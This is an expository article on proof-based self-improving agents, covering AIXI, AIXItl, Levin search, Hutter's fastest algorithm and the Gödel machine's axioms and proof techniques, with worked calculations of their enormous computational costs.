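# Proof-based self-improving agents: the Gödel machine, the cost of proof search and the Löbian obstacle

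## Universal agents, formal proofs and programs that rewrite themselves

A proof-based self-improving agent is a program that acts, or rewrites its own code, only after proving mathematically that doing so is good by a measure its designer set in advance. The best-known design is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It followed work by Marcus Hutter, at the same Swiss institute, on agents meant to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. The subject lies between artificial intelligence and mathematical logic, and two questions recur in its literature. One is whether searching for proofs takes less computation than searching blindly for good programs. The other is whether an agent that trusts only proofs can ever trust a successor that reasons as it does.

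### Agents, rewards and expected utility

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a perception, which consists of an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks the next action from the history so far, and it can be any program. The agent runs for m cycles, its lifetime, and the aim is to maximise the total reward over that lifetime. In Hutter's chess example, each cycle is one move and the agent gets a reward of 1 only at the end of a won game. An agent that maximised just the next reward would play very badly, because almost every next reward is zero.

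The total is usually uncertain, since the environment may behave randomly or the agent may not know which environment it is in. The standard approach is to average the possible totals, weighting each by its probability. This average is the expected utility. Suppose ten cycles remain. Action A brings a reward of 1 in each. Action B brings nothing in the first cycle and then, with probability 0.6, a reward of 2 in each of the other nine. A's expected utility is 10 and B's is 0.6 × 18 = 10.8, so an agent that maximises expected utility picks B, despite a 40% chance of getting nothing.

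The designer chooses a utility function, which assigns a single number to the agent's life or what remains of it. Schmidhuber mostly uses the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the agent's lifetime, but he also allows worst-case utility, under which A would win by 10 to 0. In his set-up, computation uses up part of the agent's finite lifetime, so time spent thinking counts against its utility.

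If the designer knows the environment's probabilities, the best action can be calculated from a look-ahead tree. In each cycle, the tree branches on every action the agent could take, then on every perception that could follow. The calculation works backwards from the last cycle, averaging over the perceptions and taking the maximum over the actions. This is sufficient in principle, but the tree quickly becomes too large in practice. With only two actions and two perceptions per cycle, a tree ten cycles deep already has 4¹⁰ endings, about a million.

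### AIXI, and why nobody can run it

AIXI is Hutter's agent for the case where the probabilities are unknown. It considers every program q that could be producing its perceptions and discards those that contradict the history so far. Each survivor gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits. AIXI then takes the action with the best weighted total of future reward:

next action = arg maxₐ max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

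Here p runs over the policies that would play action a next, V(p, q) is the reward that policy p would collect from environment q between now and the last cycle, and "arg max" means the action at which the maximum occurs. The weights favour simple environments, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The only assumption about the world is that some computable probability distribution generates it. Hutter reports that AIXI's predictions converge on the true probabilities, and that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He also expects AIXI to be optimal in a stronger sense, but he gives arguments for this rather than a proof.

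No computer can run AIXI. Its sum ranges over infinitely many programs, and no general method can identify the ones that run forever without producing the next perception. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that no other way of calculating AIXI's actions would work either. Suppose AIXI were computable. Then someone could write an environment that contains a copy of AIXI, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. If AIXI follows its own policy there, it receives 0 forever and comes to predict 0 forever, so the value it assigns to that policy falls below w. But deviating would bring the full reward in an environment of weight w, so its value is at least w. This contradicts the definition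 of AIXI, which always takes the action of highest value, so AIXI cannot be computable.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, described a procedure meant to approximate AIXI by computing for longer and longer. Its trial outputs would eventually settle on the right action, but nobody could ever tell whether they had settled yet. Leike and Hutter later found that no such procedure exists in general for AIXI in its original form, partly because it is so hard to determine whether two actions tie exactly. Such a procedure does exist for an agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best, although for an infinite lifetime Leike and Hutter first had to change the definition of value.

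Computable relatives of AIXI therefore limit the candidate programs. The designer fixes a maximum program length l and a maximum running time t per cycle, and the agent runs every program within those limits and uses the best. There are about 2^l such programs, so each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For l = 100, which is a very short program, 2^l is about 10³⁰, and every further bit doubles it. The search is brute force because the agent is meant to be universal. Any guidance about which candidates are promising would assume something about the environment, or at least about what good programs look like. Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would "probably be a very difficult task". Identifying the best program is a further difficulty, because a program may report a high expected reward for its own plan, and the agent needs some reason to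 believe the report. AIXItl, Hutter's own computable version, relies on a proof for this.

### Formal systems: checking a proof and finding one

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a machine must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, and the last statement is the theorem. The standard example for arithmetic is Peano arithmetic. It has a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction that supplies one axiom for every formula with a free variable. Peano arithmetic therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a routine check of a statement's form shows whether it is one of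 them.

A program can check a proof by examining each line against the axioms and the earlier lines, and the work grows modestly with the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder. Generating all strings of symbols in order of length and checking each one will always find a proof if one exists, but the number of strings grows exponentially with length, and the search never ends if the statement has no proof. For systems as strong as Peano arithmetic, no program can calculate from the statement how far to search before giving up. Such a limit would let a machine decide whether any statement is a theorem, which is impossible for these systems. A machine can list the theorems, but it has no general way to recognise a statement that isn't one.

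### How arithmetic can talk about proofs and programs

Statements of Peano arithmetic are about numbers. Gödel coded symbols, formulas and proofs as numbers so that these statements could also be about proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* calls the coding "a purely mechanical routine". Sider's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives a simple version in which each symbol has a number, such as 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". To code a string, one takes the first few primes in order, raises each to the number of the corresponding symbol and multiplies the results. The formula 0=0 becomes 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. Since every number has only one prime factorization, 2,430 codes no other formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method can be applied to their codes to give one very large number for the whole proof.

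Checking a proof is now a calculation. "The number n codes a proof of the formula with code k" is a statement about n and k, like "n is divisible by k" but longer, and Peano arithmetic can express it. Peano arithmetic can therefore also express "there is a number n that codes a proof of the formula P". Logicians abbreviate that statement as □P and read the box as "it is provable that". The box always means provability in a particular formal system, here Peano arithmetic.

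□P is a different statement from P, since □P is about the existence of a proof, while P might be about prime numbers. If the system proves P, it also proves □P, because the proof of P has a code, and the calculation that verifies the code can itself be written out as a proof. Löb's theorem severely limits when a system can prove "if □P then P", even though this statement only says that P is true if the system proves it.

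Programs can be treated the same way. A computer's memory is a string of bits, which is a number, and a run of a program is a sequence of such numbers linked by the fixed rules of the machine. "This program halts with output 7" is therefore a statement of arithmetic. Schmidhuber prefers to write the rules of the machine directly as axioms. One of his examples states that the register holding the position of the current instruction goes up by one at each step, unless a certain bit signals a jump. From enough axioms of this kind one can derive what any given program will do over any given number of steps, though the derivation may be long.

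### Consistent is weaker than sound

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so an agent that relied on one could "prove" that any rewrite of itself was beneficial. A system is sound if all its theorems are true. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, the definition of consistency does not refer to what the statements mean, whereas soundness depends on an intended interpretation. A sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

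Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, provides an example. Practically all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, a statement written as "not □(0=1)". If we add the opposite, □(0=1), as a new axiom, the enlarged system is still consistent, because a contradiction in it would let Peano arithmetic alone prove "not □(0=1)", which the theorem rules out. But the new axiom, which is also a theorem of the enlarged system, is false, because it states that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in Peano arithmetic, and no such number exists.

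The falsehood can affect what an agent does. Consider a program that goes through the proofs of Peano arithmetic one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0=1. The enlarged system proves that this program will halt, but the program actually runs for ever. For any particular number of steps, the system also proves, correctly, that the program has not halted by then. The system remains consistent, because "it halts at some time" is compatible with "it has not halted by step one trillion". An agent that reasoned in this system might start the program and wait for the result, because it had a formally valid proof that the program would halt.

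### A program that contains its own description

To prove something about a rewrite of itself, an agent needs a description of the code it is running. Schmidhuber sees "no fundamental problem" in making this description part of the code, since software can include a program that prints the software. The code therefore doesn't need to store a description that contains a description of itself, and so on without end.

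An instruction in English shows how such a program works:

Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction produces exactly the text above. The quoted part holds only the first half of the instruction, and copying it supplies the rest. A self-printing program likewise consists of a stored text and a routine that uses the text twice, once as instructions and once as data. The program is finite in length, and the routine can pass the finished copy to any other part of the program, such as a proof searcher, instead of printing it.

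To know what the text does, the agent needs the axioms about the hardware described above as well as a copy of the text. Schmidhuber's axioms also record the contents of memory at the first time step, and this record stays correct however much the memory changes later. The agent can derive later states from the starting state and the rules of the machine, or read parts of its present memory directly where that is quicker. The initial program can also contain the hardware description. A proof can then refer to the search that is producing it, including how much of the agent's life the search would use up if it continued.

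### A proof in place of a test

An agent can solve some problems without formal proofs, because it can test candidate solutions directly. To factor a large number, for example, a program can propose factors and check them with a quick multiplication. Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time, relies on quick checks like this.

An agent with a single life has no such check. The value of a policy is its total reward over the agent's whole lifetime, so measuring it directly means following the policy until the end. The agent could test only one program this way, and as Schmidhuber observes, "afterwards life would be over". Trying out single actions is hardly better. Hutter considers an agent that lives for about 2³² cycles, roughly four billion, and faces 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pairs of action and perception, so most situations never occur even once. The result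 of a test can also come too late to be useful. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and which action leads to which reward depends on which of two environments the agent is in. An agent that tries the wrong action can't recover, and no policy that lacks this information can do well in both environments.

A proof can sometimes settle such a question in advance. If the agent's axioms describe the environment well enough, it may be able to prove that one course of action has higher expected utility than another without following either. It need only show which value is larger, not calculate both. Checking the proof takes a small part of the agent's remaining life, though finding it may take much more. Hutter's algorithms and the Gödel machine all accept a program or a rewrite because of a proof about its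 behaviour, which they have not observed and, in the case of a whole life, could observe only once.

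## Searching all proofs for a fast program: Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl

Hutter's two proof-based designs extend Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and checks their answers.

### Levin search

Levin search applies to inversion problems, where the task is to find a y for which g(y) = x, given a value x and a function g that is easy to calculate. Factoring is an example, with g as multiplication. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the search as giving each program p of ℓ(p) bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time. These fractions add up to at most 1 as long as the programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The search calculates g(y) for each candidate y that a program prints, and stops when the result is x.

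Suppose some program p would find a solution, and finding and checking it would take T steps. Levin search then needs at most 2^(ℓ(p)) · T steps. If p is 20 bits long and T is 1,000, p gets about one step in a million and the search ends within about a billion steps. Nobody needs to know p beforehand. The factor 2^(ℓ(p)) stays the same however large x becomes, so if p's running time grows slowly with the size of the problem, the search's does too. But the factor is enormous for all but the shortest programs.

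A simpler version ignores length. It runs the first program on a list at every second step, the second program at every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The k-th program then gets one step in 2^k. Hutter points out that this search is slower than the more careful one only by a constant factor, even though programs far down the list get so few steps, because the more careful search is itself a program on the list and the simple search eventually runs it.

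The check is essential because an arbitrary program can print anything. If g takes long to calculate, every candidate takes long to check. Some problems don't have the right form for Levin search, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, because there is nothing to test if a program prints "no". Hutter also lists matrix multiplication and reinforcement learning, the problem of an agent that has to maximise reward. He notes that researchers have still used Levin search successfully on some difficult learning problems, despite its large factor.

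### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's algorithm requires a proof about a program instead of a check on its answer. The user supplies either a program p\* that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, or a formal specification of the problem. The algorithm looks for pairs (p, t), where p is a program and t is a program that calculates a time limit from the input. A pair qualifies if a formal system proves that p gives the same output as p\* on every input and never takes more than t(x) steps on input x. The algorithm runs three processes in parallel.

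Process A gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in order of length, and if the last line of a proof states that some pair (p, t) qualifies, process A adds the pair to a list.

Process B also gets 10%. It calculates the time limits t(x) of all listed pairs for the input x in parallel, as in Levin search, giving each pair a share of 2^(−ℓ(p)−ℓ(t)). When it finds a limit lower than any before, it records the limit as t_fast and the program as p_fast.

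Process C uses the remaining 80% to compute the answer. It runs p_fast, the program with the lowest limit so far, for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each run starts afresh and uses the latest p_fast, which is p\* until process B finds something. As soon as a program finishes, process C prints the result and stops all three processes.

Unlike a Levin search over programs proven correct, this algorithm also uses a proven time limit for each program. Process A will find a great many correct programs, and without the limits process C would have to divide its time among them, which would bring back the factor 2^(ℓ(p)). With the limits, process C can compare the programs before running them and run one at a time. The doubling prevents it from getting stuck in a slow program that it started before a better one was found.

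Hutter proves that the total running time on input x satisfies

time(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p

for every program p that has a qualifying pair (p, t_p). Here time_tp(x) is the time it takes to calculate the limit t_p(x), and the constants d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. For most practical algorithms the limit is a simple formula, so the middle term soon becomes negligible as inputs grow. Since c_p doesn't grow at all, the algorithm is eventually at most about five times slower than the best limit that anyone could prove. The theorem needs the restriction to provable programs because, by Blum's speed-up theorem, some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones.

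### How large the constants are

The constants follow from the three shares of time. Writing down and checking a proof of L bits takes on the order of L² steps, because a checker may have to compare each line with all the earlier ones. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) candidate proofs of up to L bits. Process A works a tenth of the time, so the pair (p, t_p) is on the list after at most

T_A = 10 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²) steps,

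where L is the length of the shortest proof that the pair qualifies. Process B then has to calculate t_p(x) with its own small share, and finishes by

T_B = T_A + 10 · 2^(ℓ(p)+ℓ(t_p)) · time_tp(x).

From this point on, t_fast is no higher than t_p(x). If process C has already reached rounds long enough for p_fast to finish, Hutter shows that everything ends by 4 · T_B. Otherwise process C continues doubling until a round is longer than t_fast. That round has at most 2 · t_fast steps, and all the earlier rounds together have fewer than that, which makes 4 · t_fast steps at most. With 80% of the machine, these take 5 · t_fast. Adding the two cases gives 5 · t_p(x) + 4 · T_B, and therefore

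d_p = 40 · 2^(ℓ(p)+ℓ(t_p)) and c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²).

For a proof of 1,000 bits, with the constant hidden in the O( ) set to 1, c_p is 40 · 2^1001 · 10⁶, or about 10³⁰⁹ steps. A computer that had performed 10¹⁸ steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ steps. A length of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters of text, which is very short for a proof that has to establish, line by line, that a program is correct on all inputs and how long it runs. If p and its time limit together take 200 bits, d_p is about 6 × 10⁶¹.

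The algorithm spends the time c_p only once, because process A does not depend on x and can keep its list and its place in the enumeration for the next input. But the algorithm does not speed up process A itself, a feature that Schmidhuber criticises as "hardwired".

The bound is worse for programs whose running time is hard to predict. A program's actual running time can always serve as its limit, and it can be calculated by running the program and counting the steps. But calculating the limit then takes as long as calculating the answer, so the middle term becomes d_p times the running time of p. This makes the overall factor 5 + d_p, which is larger than the factor in Levin search. Hutter's examples are the travelling salesman problem and many numerical methods that provably reach the right answer but whose running time is hard to estimate in advance.

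Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would reduce the constants. He also suggested that "holographic" proofs, which use a format that allows very fast checking, might reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. It is hard to see how this follows from his formula. Checking contributes only a factor of L², or a million, to the 10³⁰⁹ steps above, and the rest comes from the number of candidates.

### Five, four or one

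Different texts give different values for the main factor. The first version of the result, in Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000), has a factor of 5. The 2002 paper proves the same bound, but adds that giving process C a larger share of the time reduces the factor to 4 + ε, for any small ε > 0, while d_p and c_p grow in proportion to 1/ε. Hutter writes there that he could not reduce it further. Schmidhuber gives the factor as 1 + ε, a stronger bound than either version proves.

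A different schedule can still achieve the lower factor. Processes A and B use the whole machine until they have taken ε · t_fast steps, and then p_fast runs once, to the end. If the search has passed T_B by then, the final run takes at most t_p(x) steps and the search has continued for at most ε · t_p(x) steps beyond T_B, so the total is at most (1 + ε) · t_p(x) + T_B. If the switch comes before T_B, the final run takes at most 1/ε times as long as the search did, so the total is at most (1 + 1/ε) · T_B. The difference between 5 and 1 + ε therefore comes from the schedule. Its only effect on the exponential time needed to find the proof is that a smaller ε multiplies this time by a larger number.

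### Matrix multiplication as an example

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations, so 2n³ is a valid time limit. In 1969 Volker Strassen published an algorithm that needs only c · n^2.81 operations for some constant c. If the user supplies only the standard method as p\*, Hutter's algorithm still runs within 5c · n^2.81 steps plus the two smaller terms. The same argument applies to later algorithms with lower exponents.

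The guarantee extends to algorithms that nobody has discovered. Hutter considers a hypothetical algorithm that multiplies matrices in d · n² log n steps. If it exists and its correctness and speed can be proved, then Hutter's algorithm, unmodified, already multiplies matrices in 5d · n² log n steps plus a constant. Levin search could not achieve this because it would have to check each candidate product, and Hutter knew of no check that took fewer than c · n^2.81 steps.

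With c_p at 10³⁰⁹, the bound in this example improves on the standard method only for matrices with about 10¹⁰³ rows or more. Hutter observes that even Strassen's algorithm was not used in practice, because its constant c is so large that the standard method is faster at all realistic sizes, and he concedes that his own constants are "tremendous". He calls the paper another warning about O( ) notation, in which even 10⁴² counts as a constant.

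### An algorithm that cannot prove itself correct

A second theorem in the paper shows that a program can be close to both the shortest and the fastest. The construction uses the shortest program provably equivalent to p\* as the input to Hutter's algorithm, in place of p\* itself. The resulting program is only a fixed number of bits longer than that shortest program and obeys the same time bound. Searching through longer programs would therefore save only a limited number of steps.

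In the 2000 version, Hutter described this combined program as "provably equivalent" to p\*. The 2002 version dropped "provably" from the theorem, after the Dutch computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that the formal system cannot prove the equivalence. Hutter's algorithm runs whatever program process A approves. If the formal system were inconsistent, it would prove that wrong programs were equivalent to p\*, and the algorithm could print wrong answers. A proof inside the system that the algorithm is always correct would therefore amount to a proof that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Hutter shows that the algorithm is correct by reasoning about the formal system from outside. Process A works inside the system, so it will never add Hutter's own algorithm to its list.

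### AIXItl: programs that rate themselves

AIXItl came before the fastest algorithm, which Hutter says arose from it. AIXItl applies proofs to agents. In each cycle, it runs the programs within the limits l and t and uses proofs to determine which of them suggests the best action.

Hutter first considered placing the limits on the environment programs in AIXI's sum. The resulting agent is computable, but it still has to work through the entire look-ahead tree. Hutter notes that in chess it would be better than any brute-force look-ahead player with time t, but such players are very poor. AIXItl therefore limits the programs that could serve as the agent. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two approaches. Katayama's (2018) *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* says that AIXItl limits the description of the environment, which fits the variant that Hutter set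 aside. Katayama's own alternative restricts the environments to programs in languages where every program terminates. It needs neither proofs nor a maximum length, but Katayama does not count computation steps, so it offers no comparable time bound.

In AIXItl, each candidate program p prints two things in cycle k, an action and a number w_k. The number is p's rating, an estimate of the reward that p would collect from now on. The agent carries out the action with the highest rating. Without a further condition, the winner would simply be the program that printed the largest number. Hutter therefore requires a proof of a statement he calls VA(p), for "valid approximation":

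VA(p): for every cycle k and every possible history, w_k ≤ V_k(p)

Here V_k(p) is the value AIXI would assign to p, which is the weighted total of future reward in AIXI's formula. If a program satisfies VA, its estimate of its own value never exceeds V_k(p) but may be lower by any amount.

Such a statement can be proved even though V_k(p) is uncomputable, because a program can approach the value from below. It runs the environment programs one after another for longer and longer, and whenever one matches the history and gives rewards, it adds the weighted rewards to a running total. If rewards are never negative (an assumption that, as Katayama remarks, only AIXItl needs), the total never falls. The total after i steps therefore can't exceed the true value, and a proof of this needs only the structure of the program. As i grows, the ratings of such programs come arbitrarily close to the highest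 value that any policy has. A program can also check its own rating in each cycle and print 0 whenever it can't guarantee a higher one.

### The set-up phase and the cycles

The designer limits the length of programs to l, their time per cycle to t and the length of proofs to L. In the set-up phase, AIXItl generates all strings of L bits and keeps each program p for which one of the strings is a proof of VA(p). It discards any program longer than l. It then adds a timer to each remaining program, so that a program that fails to answer within t steps gets a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action for that cycle.

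The agent then starts to act. In every cycle it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, selects the one with the highest rating, carries out its action and receives the next perception. The programs keep their working memory from cycle to cycle, so they don't have to start over. Hutter doubts that any practically interesting agent works without this.

Hutter gives the set-up time as O(L² · 2^L), since there are 2^L strings and each takes on the order of L² steps to check. Schmidhuber quotes it as O(L · 2^L), but *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) already has the L². The difference hardly matters next to the exponential factor. The proofs don't shorten a cycle, which still takes O(2^l · t) time, because up to 2^l programs may remain after the set-up. AIXItl's own code is only on the order of log(l · t · L)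 bits long, as it contains little besides the three limits and the instructions for the search.

With l = 100 and t = 10⁶, a cycle takes about 10³⁶ steps. With L = 1,000, the set-up takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps, equivalent to 10²⁷¹ cycles. Hutter expects the set-up to take more time in general, because a proof of VA(p) must contain a description of p and will typically be much longer than p. He adds that the approach of the fastest algorithm can remove the factor 2^l from the cycles, but this makes the constant at the start even larger.

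### In what sense AIXItl is superior

Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than every program within the limits l and t that has a proof of VA(p) within the limit L. He defines this to mean that, in every cycle and after every history, AIXItl prints a rating at least as high as the other program's. This is true almost by definition, because AIXItl always adopts the highest rating among the programs that passed the set-up.

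The theorem therefore doesn't cover the reward that the agents receive. Suppose that one program has a true value of 10 but a provable rating of only 4, while another has a true value of 6 and a rating of 5. AIXItl follows the second program and gives up 4 units of expected reward. The proofs guarantee that the chosen program is at least as good as its rating, but a better program with a lower rating will lose to it. The true value is itself AIXI's average over many environments, so it can differ from the reward the agent receives in the one environment it is in.

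AIXItl also chooses a program again in every cycle, which creates a further gap. A program's rating refers to the reward it would collect if it stayed in control until the end. A program might win the first cycle with a justified rating of 5 and then print a rating of 0 in the second, perhaps because it ran out of time. AIXItl would then switch to the program with the highest rating at that point, which could collect much less than 5. The theorem still holds because it compares ratings cycle by cycle and doesn't cover the agent's total reward.

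Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, "in some sense", as all three limits go to infinity. But its actions cannot always settle on AIXI's as the limits grow. AIXItl is computable for any given limits, so it would then provide an approximation procedure that Leike and Hutter later ruled out. It could still converge to actions within a small margin of the best.

### Agents that the proof requirement shuts out

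Any policy can pass the set-up phase if its program always prints the rating 0, given enough room for the short proof that 0 is never too high. But that program will never win against one with a positive rating, so the proof requirement in effect excludes good behaviour that has no provable positive rating.

Some programs may satisfy VA without having a usable proof. They choose good actions and their high ratings are always justified, but the formal system cannot prove this, or the shortest proof is longer than L. AIXItl discards these programs before the first cycle. Since VA covers every possible history, the proof must also cover situations that the agent will never meet, and a program that would overrate itself in only one of them also fails.

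Other programs choose well but can't justify their choices in time. A chess program might find strong moves quickly from the pattern of the pieces but need far more than t steps to derive a good lower bound on its expected reward across all computable environments. Hutter doubts that a good decision above a certain level of complexity is ever completely separate from some kind of justification, but he grants that the justification may not translate into an estimate of V_k(p) within a reasonable time.

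Programs that depend on following their own plan are also at a disadvantage. AIXItl may switch programs in any cycle, and the new program has to continue from a position it didn't create. Hutter gives the example of chess, where it is usually difficult to take over another player's game halfway through, but changing players between games does no harm. A specialist program may therefore have to wait for a break between loosely connected episodes before its rating can be the highest. Hutter expects no problem in environments made up of independent episodes, but in others a program can steer events towards situations that only it can handle, and better programs may then be unable to replace it.

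## How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side on one computer. One acts in the environment, and the other searches for a proof that some change to the machine's own software would raise its utility. The fifth version of Schmidhuber's paper, from 2006, describes one representative machine in detail. A Gödel machine keeps searching for as long as it runs and may rewrite its own proof searcher, whereas AIXItl finishes its proof search before its first action and never changes its searcher.

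### The machine, its memory and its goal

The hardware has a single life of T time steps, where T may be unknown. The contents of its memory at step t form one string of bits, the state s(t). At each step the hardware executes one elementary operation according to a fixed rule F:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Env is the state of the environment, which may react to the machine's earlier outputs. F stands for the computer's wiring, so no program can alter it.

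The machine's state has four named parts. The variable *time* is a clock that the hardware advances by one at every step. The string x holds the input from the environment and changes only after a program requests new input. The string y holds the output, such as a control signal for a robot. The string p holds the software.

The initial software p(1) contains a problem solver, e(1), and a proof searcher with its axioms. The solver chooses the outputs and can be far from optimal. In a shorter conference version of the paper, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber suggests Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring. AIXItl or Hutter's fastest algorithm would also do. The machine uses the chosen solver until the proof searcher finds something provably better.

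The usual goal is again the expected sum of rewards over the remaining lifetime:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the average under a probability distribution μ that describes the environment. The machine may not be given μ, only a set M of candidate distributions that reflects the designer's prior knowledge. If an action would lengthen the machine's life, the extra rewards count too.

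Time spent computing lowers this sum. Suppose a machine could earn 1 unit of reward per step by acting, but spends 10⁹ steps on a proof instead. The proof is worthwhile only if it leads to a gain of more than 10⁹ units. If the agent's life is finite, the computing time that Hutter's theorem leaves in a constant can lose the agent more reward than it could ever earn back.

Many ordinary problems fit this format. For finding a short round trip through a network, Schmidhuber proposes a single reward at time T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best trip found by then. For proving or disproving Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, the reward is 1/t, where t is the time the machine takes to produce and verify the proof or disproof. In another of his examples, a robot needs a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots. Its reward is proportional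 to its lifetime, which lasts at most 100 years and ends earlier if the robot runs out of petrol or falls off a cliff.

### Six groups of axioms

The proof searcher can reason only about things that its formal system describes. Schmidhuber divides the axioms into six groups.

Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the state. On a 64-bit machine, without the conditions that exclude overflow, the earlier rule about the instruction register is that if s_1:64(t) = n and s_65(t) = 0, then s_1:64(t + 1) = n + 1. Here s_1:64 means bits 1 to 64 of the state, and bit 65 signals a jump.

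Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to instructions and physical actions, and they define how these add up over a life. One example concerns two bits that only the environment can change. Whenever they read 11, the total reward rises by 3:

if s_17:18(t₂) = 11, then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3

Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond. A weak one states only that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs. A stronger one might use Schmidhuber's "Speed Prior", which gives a low probability to environments that take a lot of computation to simulate. The strongest may describe a completely predictable environment. A stronger assumption generally makes more theorems provable, but it is more likely to be false.

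The fourth group, on uncertainty and string handling, contains the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus and probability theory, and rules for taking bit strings apart and joining them. Together with the other groups, these axioms yield forecasts. In Schmidhuber's example, if certain bits of the state and the input have given values now, the probability is above 0.998 that six particular input bits will be 011011 at some point in the next 15,597 steps. The forecast holds for every distribution in M.

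Initial-state axioms record the memory at time 1, for example s_7:9(1) = 010. Together they describe all of p(1), including the axioms themselves. The self-printing construction makes this self-description possible.

Utility axioms state the function u, such as the expected sum of rewards above.

The designer has to get the axioms right, because the machine has no independent way to confirm them. If a hardware axiom misdescribes one instruction, a formally valid proof may lead the machine to make a rewrite that crashes it. If the axioms are true but too weak to prove any target theorem, the initial software stays in place.

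### Proof techniques and their six instructions

The searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that produce proofs, instead of writing proofs symbol by symbol. It allots their running time using a variant of Levin search. A short program can write a very long proof if the proof is regular. For example, to prove what a loop does over 10,000 steps, a technique might use a loop that applies the same few rules 10,000 times.

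A proof technique may read any part of the state, including the inputs and the code of the proof searcher. It may write to only three places. One is a scratch area for temporary results. Another is a string called *switchprog*, which holds the program that would carry out the proposed rewrite. The last is *proof*, the list of theorems derived so far. The searcher clears the scratch area and *proof* before it starts each technique. The techniques can use ordinary arithmetic in the scratch area, but they need special instructions for everything else:

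| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | adds the n-th axiom to *proof* |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | applies the k-th inference rule to theorems m and n, and adds the result |
| delete-theorem(m) | removes theorem m to free memory |
| set-switchprog(m, n) | copies bits m to n of the scratch area into *switchprog* |
| state2theorem(m, n) | adds a theorem about the present contents of bits m to n of the state |
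| check() | tests whether the last theorem is a target theorem and, if so, prepares the switch |

A technique can add to *proof* only by fetching an axiom by number or applying a rule to theorems already there. If the rule doesn't fit those theorems, apply-rule stops the technique. A badly written technique can therefore waste time or derive useless theorems, but it can't produce an invalid step. Since every line is checked as it is added, the machine needs no separate proof checker, and check() only has to look at the form of the last line.

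The conference version lists only five instructions and leaves out the sixth, delete-theorem. Delete-theorem lets a proof technique discard lines it no longer needs, so a long derivation can fit into a small memory. The string left at the end may then have gaps, and an outsider could not verify the result from it. The remaining theorems are no less reliable, because later steps can use only theorems still in the list.

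### Turning an observation into a theorem

State2theorem departs from ordinary logic, because it adds a theorem that nobody has derived from the axioms. The instruction reads some bits of memory and records what it found, with the time. Suppose a technique calls state2theorem(6, 9) at step 7,770,000. It might receive the theorem

s_6:9(7775555) = 1001

The machine uses the 5,555 steps between the call and the time label to run a preliminary check and read the clock, which keeps running meanwhile.

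Schmidhuber gives two reasons for including the state2theorem instruction. It saves time, because deriving the contents of memory at step 7,775,555 from the initial state would mean reproducing millions of steps of computation as a proof. It also lets the proof searcher use inputs the machine has received from the environment. These don't follow from the initial state, so without the instruction the searcher could reason only about possible inputs.

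The bits may change while they are being read. The register that holds the position of the current instruction changes many times during the reading, because the reading routine itself consists of instructions. The routine also keeps pointers in memory, and reading them changes them. A theorem that attached an old value to a new time would be false. If a proof technique could also derive the true value from the hardware axioms, the system would be inconsistent, and its proofs of target theorems would be worthless.

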